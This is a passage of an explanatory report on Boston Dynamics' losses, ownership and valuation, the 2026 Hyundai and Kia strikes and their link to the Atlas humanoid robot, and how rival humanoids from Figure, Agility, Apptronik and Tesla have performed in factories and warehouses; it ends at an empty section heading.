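The owners of Boston Dynamics have to cover the company's losses until Atlas earns money. Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025 and nearly 1.7 trillion won from 2021 through 2025, according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*, a Reuters report from September 2026. These figures come from a filing by Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company and a part-owner of Boston Dynamics. 송 (2026), in *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저*, also cites Glovis filings but gives a slightly higher five-year total of 1.7558 trillion won.

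On either total, the 2025 loss was 70 to 80 percent larger than the average annual loss over the previous four years. Prasad has taken over a business that was moving away from profit, though growing losses are normal for a company developing an expensive new product. In October, 황 reported that the company's revenue was rising but that it still had to end its losses. Neither KSL nor 송 gives a result for 2026. Another large loss seems likely, because the company was expanding and Atlas had no ordinary customers yet.

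The owners have covered much of the losses by buying new shares. Euisun Chung, the group's executive chair, personally owns part of Boston Dynamics. iNews24's *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯* (2026) puts his total investment at about 800 billion won, including 238.9 billion in 2021 and about 120 billion for shares he plans to buy from SoftBank. The remaining 440 billion or so would have gone into the capital increases in between. Chung holds a quarter of the group's combined stake, so if the other owners contributed in proportion, the group put in about 1.8 trillion won, almost exactly the amount Boston Dynamics lost.

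### SoftBank's right to sell

When the group agreed to buy 80 percent of Boston Dynamics in 2020, SoftBank kept the rest and received a put option, the right to make the group buy its remaining shares on agreed terms if Boston Dynamics had not listed in the United States. The option was due to expire on July 20, 2026, and the group announced on July 16 that SoftBank had used it, Nam reported. By then, capital increases had reduced SoftBank's share to 9.65 percent.

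The agreement also gave the group a call option, the right to buy the same shares if no listing took place in time, according to *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* (양, 2026). If both options have the same price, a sale is almost certain, because the group will want to buy if the shares are worth more than that price and SoftBank will want to sell if they are worth less. The companies have not disclosed the terms, and the two prices may differ.

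Nam reported a common view in the market that SoftBank would have kept its shares if a listing were close. That is reasonable if SoftBank was free to keep them, but the group might have bought them anyway. 양 reported that SoftBank was selling other holdings to concentrate on OpenAI, so it also had another use for the money.

### Who owns the company

The group's largest holding is through HMG Global, an investment company owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect* that the existing owners plan to divide SoftBank's shares in proportion to their current holdings. The 2021 figures in the table come from HuffPost Korea's *정의선의 보스턴다이나믹스 지분 추가 인수 가능성 놓고 한국기업거버넌스포럼·경제개혁연대 비판* (2026). The table combines the shares of Hyundai Motor and Mobis, which held them separately at the time.

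| Owner | June 2021 | July 2026 | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMG Global | 50% | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Euisun Chung | 20% | 22.6% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 10% | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 20% | 9.65% | None |

SoftBank's decision obliged the group to buy the stake, but the group's companies had only begun to review how they would do it, according to iNews24's *日 소프트뱅크, '보스턴다이나믹스' 지분 풋옵션 행사* (2026). Some reports treated the purchase as complete as soon as the group announced it. Carscoops, for example, wrote in its headline that Hyundai "now fully owns" the company. In mid-September, KSL still listed Glovis's stake as about 11 percent, the figure from before the purchase, although it may have come from an older filing. The group does not appear to have announced completion by early December.

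### Five trillion won or a hundred trillion

The group has not disclosed the price either. Korean media estimated it at about 500 billion won, which implies a value for the whole company of

500 billion ÷ 0.0965 ≈ 5.2 trillion won

or about $3.5 billion at the July exchange rate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, gave nearly the same price in dollars a month earlier. Carscoops reported "500 million won, or about $335 million", but 500 million won was only about $335,000. The dollar figure is right, and "million" should be "billion".

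Lee reported that market participants value Boston Dynamics at around 30 trillion won, nearly six times as much, and hope for more than 100 trillion after a listing. The table shows these estimates and what Chung's 25 percent would be worth at each.

| Basis | Whole company | Chung's 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price for SoftBank's shares | 5.2 trillion won | 1.3 trillion won |
| Market estimate in July 2026 | 30 trillion won | 7.5 trillion won |
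| Range cited by Samsung Securities | 50–100 trillion won | 12.5–25 trillion won |
| KB Securities, for 2035 | 128 trillion won | 32 trillion won |
| IBK Securities, for 2030 | 141 trillion won | 35 trillion won |

The most likely reason for the low price is that SoftBank and the group agreed on it, or on a formula for it, in 2020. At the 2021 valuation of about $1.1 billion, SoftBank's remaining 20 percent was worth $220 million. If SoftBank bought no more shares, it is now getting about $330 million for that stake, a return of roughly 8 percent a year, which would be ordinary for a price set in advance. At a company value of 30 trillion won, the stake would have been worth about $1.9 billion. The price could also have come from an independent appraisal that valued the company at 5.2 trillion won, in which case the market estimates would look much too high.

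The larger estimates also depend on growth that has not happened yet. 송 reported that IBK expects Boston Dynamics to sell 65,000 robots in 2030, counting Atlas, Spot and Stretch, for 10.876 trillion won. That sales volume is more than twice the planned capacity of the main factory, which will still be new. The average price would be about $124,000 per robot, so IBK apparently does not expect Atlas to become cheap for customers by then. IBK's valuation is 13 times the forecast revenue, whereas investors value most carmakers at less than one year's revenue.

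Future values also need discounting, because investors want a return for waiting and for the risk that the plan fails. At 20 percent a year, IBK's forecast of 141 trillion won in 2030 is worth about 68 trillion today, and KB's forecast of 128 trillion in 2035 is worth about 25 trillion. Both values depend on Atlas succeeding. An investor who gave that a one-in-five chance, and thought the company would otherwise be worth nothing, would pay 5 to 14 trillion won.

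The price of SoftBank's shares in Boston Dynamics is therefore poor evidence of the company's value, and the analysts' figures are not much better. A sale of new shares to an outside investor would be a better guide, because both sides would negotiate the price using current information.

### When a listing might come

In June, the business daily Edaily's *BD, 소뱅 '풋옵션' 시한 임박…현대차그룹, '외부 투자' 가능성 솔솔* (2026) suggested that Hyundai Motor Group was in no hurry to list Boston Dynamics and might bring in outside investors, even if that reduced its own stake. Korean media mentioned Samsung Electronics and Google as candidates. Eight days later, Newsway's *'삼성 참여설' 돌던 보스턴다이내믹스* (2026) reported that the group had chosen to buy out SoftBank instead.

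Expectations of a listing then rose again. An analyst at Hana Securities hoped that the group would pick banks in the second half of 2026 to manage a Nasdaq listing. Lee reported that the market expected the listing around 2028, when Atlas should be working in factories. But Ho-sung Song, the president of Kia, told investors that the group had not decided on a date or whether to raise outside money, and the group told Nam that "nothing has been determined".

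An early listing looked even less likely in September, when a senior group executive with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters anonymously that listing in 2027 "won't be easy". KSL explained that Boston Dynamics was still unprofitable and had not put Atlas to work on a large scale. 송 argued that this was not a postponement, since the group had never set a date. That is formally correct, but investors who had been counting on 2027 still had to change their plans.

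Joon-sung Kim, an analyst at Meritz Securities, expects a listing in 2029 or 2030, because the group first has to collect operating data and improve the robots before it can sell many to outside customers. This seems more realistic than 2028. Atlas is only due to start regular factory work that year, so a company listing in 2028 could show investors at most a few months of results. By 2030 it could have about two years of them. It could still list earlier if investors were willing to buy shares before seeing those results, as they sometimes are with AI companies.

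At the 2025 rate of loss, each year of delay before a listing would cost the owners more than 500 billion won, of which Chung's share would be about 130 billion. Listing in 2030 instead of 2028 would therefore cost them about a trillion won more, excluding any new factory. The group can afford this more easily than a startup could, and SoftBank's exit removes the only owner whose contract set a deadline for listing. However, Hyundai Motor's shareholders are already less enthusiastic. The shares more than doubled early in 2026 after the group showed the new Atlas, but had lost much of that gain by September, when they were up 25 percent for the year, compared with 60 percent for the Korean market as a whole.

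### What Chung stands to gain

Chung runs the group, but he does not own enough of it to make his control secure. Its main companies hold shares in one another in a ring: Hyundai Mobis is the largest shareholder in Hyundai Motor, Hyundai Motor in Kia, and Kia in Mobis. Chung owns very little of Mobis. To strengthen his position, he would need money to buy Mobis shares or to pay the tax on shares he receives from his father, the group's former chair.

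His stake in Boston Dynamics gives him no votes in any of those companies, but after a listing he could sell it or borrow against it. Edaily's *보스턴다이나믹스 완전 자회사화…정의선 두 가지 셈법* (2026) interpreted the buyout partly as a way to ease his succession, and *현대차 미래 퍼즐 '보스턴다이내믹스'···100% 베팅 의미* (권, 2026) also linked it to his long-term control of the group. The headline of *현대차그룹, 보스턴다이내믹스 지분 100% 품는다...정의선 회장 지분가치 10조 달할듯* (김, 2026) put the future value of his stake at about 10 trillion won, more than 12 times what he will have invested. That figure assumes the company is worth 40 trillion won; at the price SoftBank is reportedly getting, his stake would be worth 1.3 trillion won.

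Two Korean organizations that campaign for better corporate governance want the group's companies, not Chung, to buy SoftBank's shares. Economic Reform Solidarity, which has objected to Chung's personal stake since December 2020, argued in June that he should not buy any of the shares even if he has a right to some of them. The Korean Corporate Governance Forum made a similar argument to Hyundai Motor's board on July 21 and said a purchase by Chung could test Korea's amended company law. HuffPost Korea reported that the dispute concerns a company law rule that forbids directors from taking business opportunities that belong to their company, and a fair trade rule that restricts a group from handing such opportunities to its controlling family.

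The more Boston Dynamics is worth, the stronger this objection is, so the group's supporters strengthen it when they argue that the company is worth more. Chung would pay about 120 billion won for another 2.4 percent. If the company is worth 30 trillion won, those shares are worth 720 billion, and he gains 600 billion that the group's companies could have had. If it is worth only 5.2 trillion, he pays a fair price and the companies lose nothing.

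Chung's defenders point to the financial risk he took. Newsway's *지분율보다 '위험 부담'···정의선, 미래 로봇사업에 '운명' 묶었다* (2026) reported that many in Korean business see his investment as a sign that he takes responsibility for the robot plan, although others worry about conflicts of interest. He invested hundreds of billions of won while Boston Dynamics was losing money, and a proportional purchase would keep his share of the group's combined stake at the quarter he has held since 2021. But critics also object to that original quarter, and the risk he shared does not settle who was entitled to make the investment.

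The group's stated reasons support full ownership, regardless of who buys the shares. It told Nam that the purchase would bring "faster decision-making and business execution", and according to Carscoops it also expects more freedom over long-term investment and a possible listing. The argument about speed is weak, because the group already held more than 90 percent. A simpler ownership structure could make it easier to raise money or arrange a listing, but Chung would not need to buy any of the shares himself to achieve this.

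Chung's stake could also affect ordinary business between the companies. If Hyundai and Kia paid a high price for robots, or Mobis charged a low price for actuators, profit would move from companies where he owns much less to Boston Dynamics, where he would own 25 percent directly. Shareholders in Hyundai Motor, Kia and Mobis therefore have reason to ask who approves those prices, especially before a listing, when each extra won of profit could add many won to the value of his shares. Nothing suggests that he has set prices for his own benefit, and there are good reasons to support a young business.

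## The 2026 strikes at Hyundai's Korean plants

Investors liked the plan for Atlas, but Hyundai Motor's Korean workers objected within three weeks of seeing the robot. On January 22, 2026, their union warned that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without its agreement and predicted "employment shocks", according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), a Reuters report.

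The union is a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union and has nearly 40,000 members at car plants in Ulsan, Jeonju and Asan, and at other sites. It also complained in January that two Korean plants were short of work because the group had moved production to the Metaplant in Georgia, as 김 (2026) reported in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”*. The union attributed Hyundai's interest in robots to labor costs. It calculated that three workers covering a job around the clock cost 300 million won a year, at an average salary of 100 million won (about $70,000), while a robot needs only upkeep after purchase.

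That comparison is too favorable to Atlas because it assumes the robot can work all day at a person's pace. But the union is right that high wages make Korea a promising place for Atlas. At $35 an hour, with the same upkeep and supervision as in the American payback example, a robot working two shifts at about 70 percent of a person's pace could pay for itself in two years.

### The union's demands

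On April 16, delegates agreed on the union's demands for the year's wage talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Union Demands Even Larger Performance Bonus Than Samsung Union* (2026). Most were about money. The union wanted 149,600 won (a little over $100) more in monthly base pay and a performance bonus of 30 percent of the previous year's net profit. Financial News (2026) calculated in May that this bonus would cost 3.11 trillion won, more than Hyundai's operating profit in the first quarter. The union also wanted to raise the regular bonus from 750 to 800 percent of monthly pay.

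The union asked Hyundai to raise the retirement age from 60 to as much as 65, to match the starting age of the national pension, so that workers would not go years without a wage or a pension. Two other demands related more to robots. One was for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, explained this as a promise that no one would lose their job or face worse working conditions because of new technology.

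The other was a fixed monthly salary. Hyundai's factory workers earn part of their income from overtime and night shifts, so they could lose money to automation without losing their jobs. Suppose a worker earns 4 million won a month for normal hours and 1 million for overtime and nights. If robots took over half of the extra hours, the worker's pay would fall by 10 percent. With a fixed salary of 5 million won, it would stay the same.

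虎嗅网 considered fixed wages the pay demand most closely connected with automation. They would reduce Hyundai's savings from robots, because cutting a worker's hours would no longer cut the wage bill. Experts cited by Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks* warned that fixed wages could lower productivity.

### From the strike vote to the full-day strike

Talks began on May 6 and broke down on June 12. The union complained that management would not make an offer on 12 of its other demands, Financial News reported. On June 24, 34,371 of the union's 39,668 members voted to strike, according to *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026). That was 87 percent of all members and 92 percent of those who voted. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) used the 92 percent figure and described the vote as a demand for a veto over robots. On June 25, a state labor committee suspended its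 mediation, which gave the union the legal right to strike.

The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), a widely used story from the Yonhap news agency, wrongly gave the union 400,000 members, ten times the number in its own vote counts.

In early July, Hyundai and its union were getting closer on pay but still disagreed on retirement and new hiring, 양 (2026) reported in *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*. The union then rejected a revised offer, which it called an attempt to deceive its members, according to Edaily. The strikes began on July 13, with workers on each shift leaving two hours early for three days. Later partial strikes lasted four hours per shift, and on August 21 the union held an eight-hour strike, its first full-day strike since 2016. There were 15 strikes, totaling 60 hours per worker, according to 최 (2026) in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급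 400%+1270만원*.

Because the plants run two shifts, the production lines lost 120 hours. Industry sources estimated the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) gave a lower estimate of more than 1 trillion won.

The higher estimate is more plausible. It implies that Hyundai's Korean plants build 460 vehicles an hour, or about 1.8 million in a year of 4,000 working hours, which is close to their real output. It also implies an average price of 42 million won, or about $30,000. If the plants lost 55,200 vehicles but only 1 trillion won in sales, the average price would be about $13,000, too low for Hyundai's range. The lower estimate may predate the last strikes.

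Neither figure measures Hyundai's lost profit, because the company did not have to buy parts for cars it did not build and planned to make up some of the lost production later in the year.

The workers also lost wages by striking. At the average salary the union gave in January, 60 hours of pay comes to about 3 million won. By mid-July, Hyundai had offered a raise of 89,000 won a month and a performance bonus of 350 percent of monthly pay plus 10 million won. The final agreement increased the raise to 100,000 won a month and the bonus to 400 percent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won. For the average worker, lost wages therefore offset much of the first year's gain from striking.

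### How far the strikes were about robots

Many foreign journalists attributed the strikes to robots. Semafor's *Hyundai workers in South Korea strike over humanoids* (2026) is typical, although the report also mentioned wages and bonuses. Ars Technica's *Fear of humanoid robots spurs human workers to strike* (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal's description of the strike as the car industry's first factory stoppage to address humanoid robots. Some Korean coverage was similar. *완성차 하투, 임금보다 '미래 일감' 요구…AI·로봇이 바꾼 노사협상* (이, 2026) contrasted earlier summer strikes over pay with that year's concern about jobs after automation.

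Hyundai disputed this, telling Ars Technica that the union's demands were about pay, bonuses and retirement, and that robots in Korean plants were "not part of the current labor-management discussions" (*Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks*, July 22, 2026). The company had good reason to play down a conflict over its most admired product, and its statement is hard to reconcile with the agreement it signed a month later, which includes a passage on robotics. The statement may have been narrowly true, because Hyundai had no date for using Atlas in Korea.

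Still, most of the evidence suggests that the strikes were mainly about money. Financial News reported in July that the biggest issues were the wage increase and the regular bonus. When the dispute ended, both 최 and 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) listed the main disagreements as pay, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, without mentioning robots. The union had also held partial strikes in 2025, before the group showed the production version of Atlas.

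The Korean chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix agreed to record bonuses in 2026, which raised expectations at Hyundai. According to an article on the Chinese portal Sina, Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, said Hyundai's workers felt deprived after Samsung's staff won more money. He thought the union knew many of its own demands were unrealistic.

The strikes would probably have happened without Atlas, and the settlement is perhaps the best evidence. The union held out for more money through six weeks of strikes, but it accepted an agreement without a veto or a job guarantee. No robots were due in Korea yet, so bonuses were more urgent. But Reuters still listed protection against AI among the demands of the August strike, and Lee described new technology as one of the main obstacles to a deal, so the strikes might have been shorter without Atlas.

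### The agreement of August 25

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal early on August 25, 111 days after talks began. The table compares the union's main demands with the deal's terms, as reported in The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) and the reports on robots.

| Demand | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 149,600 won more in monthly base pay | 100,000 won more |
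| Performance bonus of 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus of 800% instead of 750% | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement at up to 65 | Later retirement only if the law changes |
| Fixed monthly salary | Talks in the medium to long term |
| Job guarantees related to AI | Shared information and talks about employment |
| Reinstatement of dismissed members | No |

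Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and to drop ten legal claims worth 21 billion won against the union. The union valued the whole package at about 41 million won per member.

Members approved the deal on August 31, with 19,183 of the 31,166 voters (61.55 percent) in favor. Those in favor made up only 48.4 percent of the whole membership. World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers' union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) attacked the settlement. "Imposes" is the wrong word for a contract that won a clear majority of votes, though a sizable minority, 38 percent, voted against it.

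Hyundai and its union agreed that physical AI and robotics were essential to the company's future. The company promised to "transparently share information on new projects", and both sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry. They will also discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), a story from Reuters, whose reporters saw the agreement.

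None of the published terms gives the union a veto, guarantees anyone's job or limits the number of robots. In January the union had demanded that Hyundai reach an agreement with it before bringing in Atlas, but the terms only require Hyundai to talk to the union. The union did gain earlier warning, so if Hyundai shares its plans honestly, workers will have time to ask for retraining or protected pay before the first robot arrives.

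권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, interpreted the deal as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. This interpretation overstates what the union gained. They also report that more than 2,000 production workers retire each year, so at least 4,000 will leave in 2027 and 2028. If Hyundai hires only the agreed 500, it will have at least 3,500 fewer workers, equal to about one in eleven of the union's members.

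The union can raise the subject again. Darth Sahara (2026), a pseudonymous writer for the Russian site iXBT, explained in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* that a Korean labor law that took effect in 2026 can make company decisions subject to collective bargaining if they significantly change working conditions. Bringing Atlas to Ulsan could well qualify. iNews24 reported that Hyundai is also about to rebuild one of its plants and another production line, and will have to move many workers to other jobs. The rebuilding would be a convenient time to design work areas around robots, if Hyundai wanted to do so.

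### Whether the robots would take jobs

The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reports Hyundai's argument that Atlas will mainly do repetitive and dangerous work that people avoid. The company also says that robots need people to train, supervise and maintain them, and that its workers could move into these better jobs. The union does not consider this enough protection, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyundai Workers Strike Over Atlas Humanoid Deployment*. In January, it responded that workers would not welcome the plan "under any circumstances" because of the shock to employment, and an official said younger members were asking more questions about how long their careers would last.

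The argument about dangerous work is strong for some jobs. A worker who lifts heavy parts all day may injure a back or shoulder, and a robot that did the lifting would help even if it saved no money. But the worker may be worse off if the robot leaves them with an easier job that pays less, or with no job.

New jobs working with robots could replace only some of the jobs lost to them. If one worker looks after eight robots and each robot does one person's work per shift, eight jobs become one. Maintenance and training would add a few more, but Hyundai cannot keep everyone and also save the wages that are supposed to pay for Atlas.

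Retirement could make the change less painful. More than 2,000 production workers leave each year, so Hyundai could bring in thousands of robots without dismissing anyone. Current members would keep their jobs, but the company would hire fewer young people and the union would shrink. If the law changed and most workers stayed until 65, robots would have fewer vacancies to fill, and Hyundai would have to either wait or cut jobs that people still held.

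### Kia's union

Kia's workers negotiated separately. Their union asked for the same 149,600 won increase in base pay, a bonus of 30 percent of operating profit (about 2.7 trillion won), a four-and-a-half-day week and later retirement. The Korea Daily's list of demands includes nothing on robots, although Kia also plans to use Atlas, starting at its American plant in 2029. A shorter week could protect jobs from automation by spreading the remaining work among more people, but it would also appeal to workers who weren't worried about automation.

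The union had announced partial strikes for August 26 to 28. Kia reached a tentative deal on August 25, the same day as Hyundai, with the same 100,000 won increase in base pay. In a separate agreement, the two sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn Kia's growth into stable employment. This is even vaguer than Hyundai's text, since it commits them only to trying. Members were due to vote on August 28, and approval would have given Kia a sixth straight year without a strike.

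### Why Atlas starts in Georgia

The Metaplant is a practical place to start because Atlas trains next door and the plant is already highly automated. According to 虎嗅网, it opened with about 750 robots and 1,450 employees, or one robot for every two people, compared with one for every seven in a traditional car plant. Hyundai also wants to raise the plant's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028, so the first humanoids could fill new jobs rather than replace existing workers.

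Labor relations are also easier at the Metaplant, which opened without a union, like most foreign carmakers' plants in the American South, and does not appear to have gained one since. Hyundai does not appear to have given this as a reason for choosing the plant. But it says it will decide about other sites "in dialogue with the employees and workforce representatives", which in Korea means talking to a union that has just stopped production for 120 hours. Results from Georgia would help Hyundai in those talks if the robots proved safe and nobody lost a job; otherwise, they would help the union.

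Using Atlas first in Georgia could still take work away from Ulsan, even if no humanoids enter the Korean plant. If Atlas makes cars cheaper to build in Georgia, Hyundai will have more reason to move production out of Korea, which the union says is already happening. A veto over robots in Korea would not prevent this. It would be hard to prove that Atlas was responsible, because the 15 percent American tariff on Korean cars already gives Hyundai a reason to build more cars in the United States.

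## What rival humanoid robots have done in factories and warehouses

As of December 2026, Atlas was not doing regular work in any factory, but several rival humanoids had worked for months at carmakers and warehouse operators. Their results are the best available guide to what Hyundai can expect from Atlas.

### Figure 02 at BMW

The closest precedent for Hyundai's plan is at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American startup Figure AI put its second humanoid, Figure 02, to work in 2025. BMW spokesman Torka writes in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars over ten months. It placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, a frame that holds the parts in position while ordinary robot arms weld them.

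Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* adds that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. 虎嗅网 reported that BMW also disclosed both numbers. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. Each car needed three parts, so a full set took about 150 seconds on average.

BMW's line required a set every 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. That pace works out to about 129 parts an hour, so Figure 02 averaged 56 percent of the required rate. This average may understate the robot's working speed, because the 1,250 hours may include early tests and line stoppages. But a person working at the required pace could have loaded all the parts in 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work.

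The robots also worked less than "ten months" suggests. Figure describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. On that schedule, one robot would work 1,250 hours in 125 shifts, or about six months. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots. They may have taken turns, and setup and testing probably took much of the remaining time.

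Figure gave its reliability targets but not its results. It wanted the robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 percent of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. At one cycle every 84 seconds, a ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles, so a 1 percent error rate would mean about four bad loads. The robot would have to correct these itself to meet the second target. Figure reported "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number, and said the forearm failed most often. It redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

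Neither company has said what BMW paid or whether the robots saved any labor. BMW concluded only that humanoids can safely do precise, repeatable work in real production. The evidence supports this, since the robots had to place parts within 5 mm of the right position and worked on cars that BMW sold.

Figure's next job at Spartanburg is more relevant to Hyundai. In June 2026, BMW announced that the newer Figure 03 would start on parts sequencing, the job Hyundai has picked for Atlas but does not plan to start until 2028. Figure could have more than a year's head start, although BMW does not appear to have published any results from this second project.

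### Digit, the humanoid with a paying customer

Agility Robotics' Digit has an easier job at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit lifts plastic boxes called totes off small mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor, while Agility's software coordinates the handover, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Totes are rigid and similar in shape, and they do not have to be placed precisely on the conveyor, so Digit can use simple grippers instead of hands with fingers.

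The layout also makes it easier to keep people away from Digit. Mobile robots bring it the totes and a conveyor carries them off, so nobody has to enter its area during normal work. The new Digit 5 is meant to work near people without physical barriers, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026), but the older Digits at GXO presumably still need barriers.

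GXO pays for this work under a multi-year contract it signed in June 2024, after a trial that began in late 2023, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*. The contract is for "robots as a service", which means GXO pays a fee instead of buying the machines. A paid contract is stronger evidence than a trial that the customer expects some benefit, even if part of that benefit is what it learns.

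In November 2025, Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) announced the best-known result from the site, that Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 totes. If they moved all of those totes after the contract began, together they averaged about 270 per weekday. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis of Agility's stock market filings, found that Agility listed three robots at GXO in October 2026. If there were three throughout, each moved about 90 totes a day. At one tote a minute, that would take an hour and a half, so the robots either worked slowly or were idle for much of the day.

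Agility says Digit is about 98 percent accurate at GXO "while on-task", which would mean about five mistakes a day at that volume. It also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its robots, including those in other customers' operations and other programs. It does not publish totes per robot per hour, uptime or how often a person has to help.

Agility has disclosed more about its finances because it went public on November 5, 2026. In the first half of the year, it sold no robots and had revenue of only $174,362. Management gave investors an example in which one robot brings in $500,000 over five years, or $50,000 every six months. At that rate, three or four robots would bring in the revenue Agility reported, although early customers may have got a discount. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $1.8 million and its operating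 loss at close to $140 million.

GXO has not made money from its humanoids either. Nexithon Technologies reported that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said a return was still a couple of years away. But GXO plans to put Digits in two more warehouses in early 2027. A second order from a customer that knows the robot's faults is better evidence of its usefulness than a first trial. No outside company has yet placed a large order for Atlas.

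Other customers have very few Digits. The parts maker Schaeffler says it has three in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary had contracted for seven and was deploying three in April. Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 of the new robots over three years. But the order is from a single customer with ties to Agility, and Agility has to meet milestones first.

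That order implies a rough price for humanoid labor of $100,000 per robot per year, or $25 an hour on two shifts. If Boston Dynamics could charge the same for an Atlas that cost $130,000 to build, the fees would cover that cost in about 16 months, before maintenance and support.

### Apptronik's conditional plan

GXO is also working with Apptronik, whose Apollo robot uses the same family of Google DeepMind models as Atlas. On November 12 the two companies signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, starting in late 2027. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the plan depends on successful trials. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese report, says the robots must meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

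Apollo reached 96 percent of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as kitting (gathering the items that belong in a set), the most encouraging productivity figure for any of these robots. In the earlier payback example, Atlas needed only about 60 percent of a person's pace on two shifts. But that example assumed one worker could supervise eight robots, and the report does not give the number of interventions during Apollo's tests. A robot may also do better in a prepared test than in a warehouse at its busiest time of year.

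GXO has more than 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees, so even the full order would provide only about one robot per site. It also has agreements with a third supplier, Reflex Robotics. GXO can compare all three suppliers and drop the weakest, which makes it a more demanding customer than a carmaker that owns its supplier.

### Tesla's production and its delays

Tesla builds far more humanoids than Boston Dynamics but has few useful jobs for them. Weekly output of its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, rose from a few dozen in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred in August, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Most of those robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. The ones in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas.

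Tesla wants to build a million robots a year at Fremont, or about 20,000 a week. A rate of 300 a week would be 1.5 percent of that. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that several thousand Optimus robots would be doing useful work by the end of that year. By October 2026 he expected to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he also said then that reaching full speed at Fremont would take at least a year. In December he predicted large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

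Musk said that Tesla still had to improve the robot's hands and AI and make it durable enough not to wear out after a month of use. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks, because it has no fleet of robots already collecting data, as it does with cars. A large rise in production therefore might not put more robots to work.

Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. But Tesla did state that its current manufacturing process was suitable for commercial products, 胡 (2026) reported in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. The process may be suitable even though the design is not finished, and Boston Dynamics could be in the same position if it builds its factory before Atlas is ready.

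The table compares the American companies' production with their plans.

| Robot | Production in 2026 | Planned capacity | Regular industrial work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | About four a month early in the year; capacity of one a day in October | 30,000 a year, including other robots | None |
| Optimus | Several hundred a week in August | 1 million a year | Supervised tasks in Tesla's plants |
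| Digit | About 10 of the newest model by November | Up to 10,000 a year | A few robots each at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota |
| Apollo | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known; first at GXO planned for late 2027 |

### Unitree and the Chinese market

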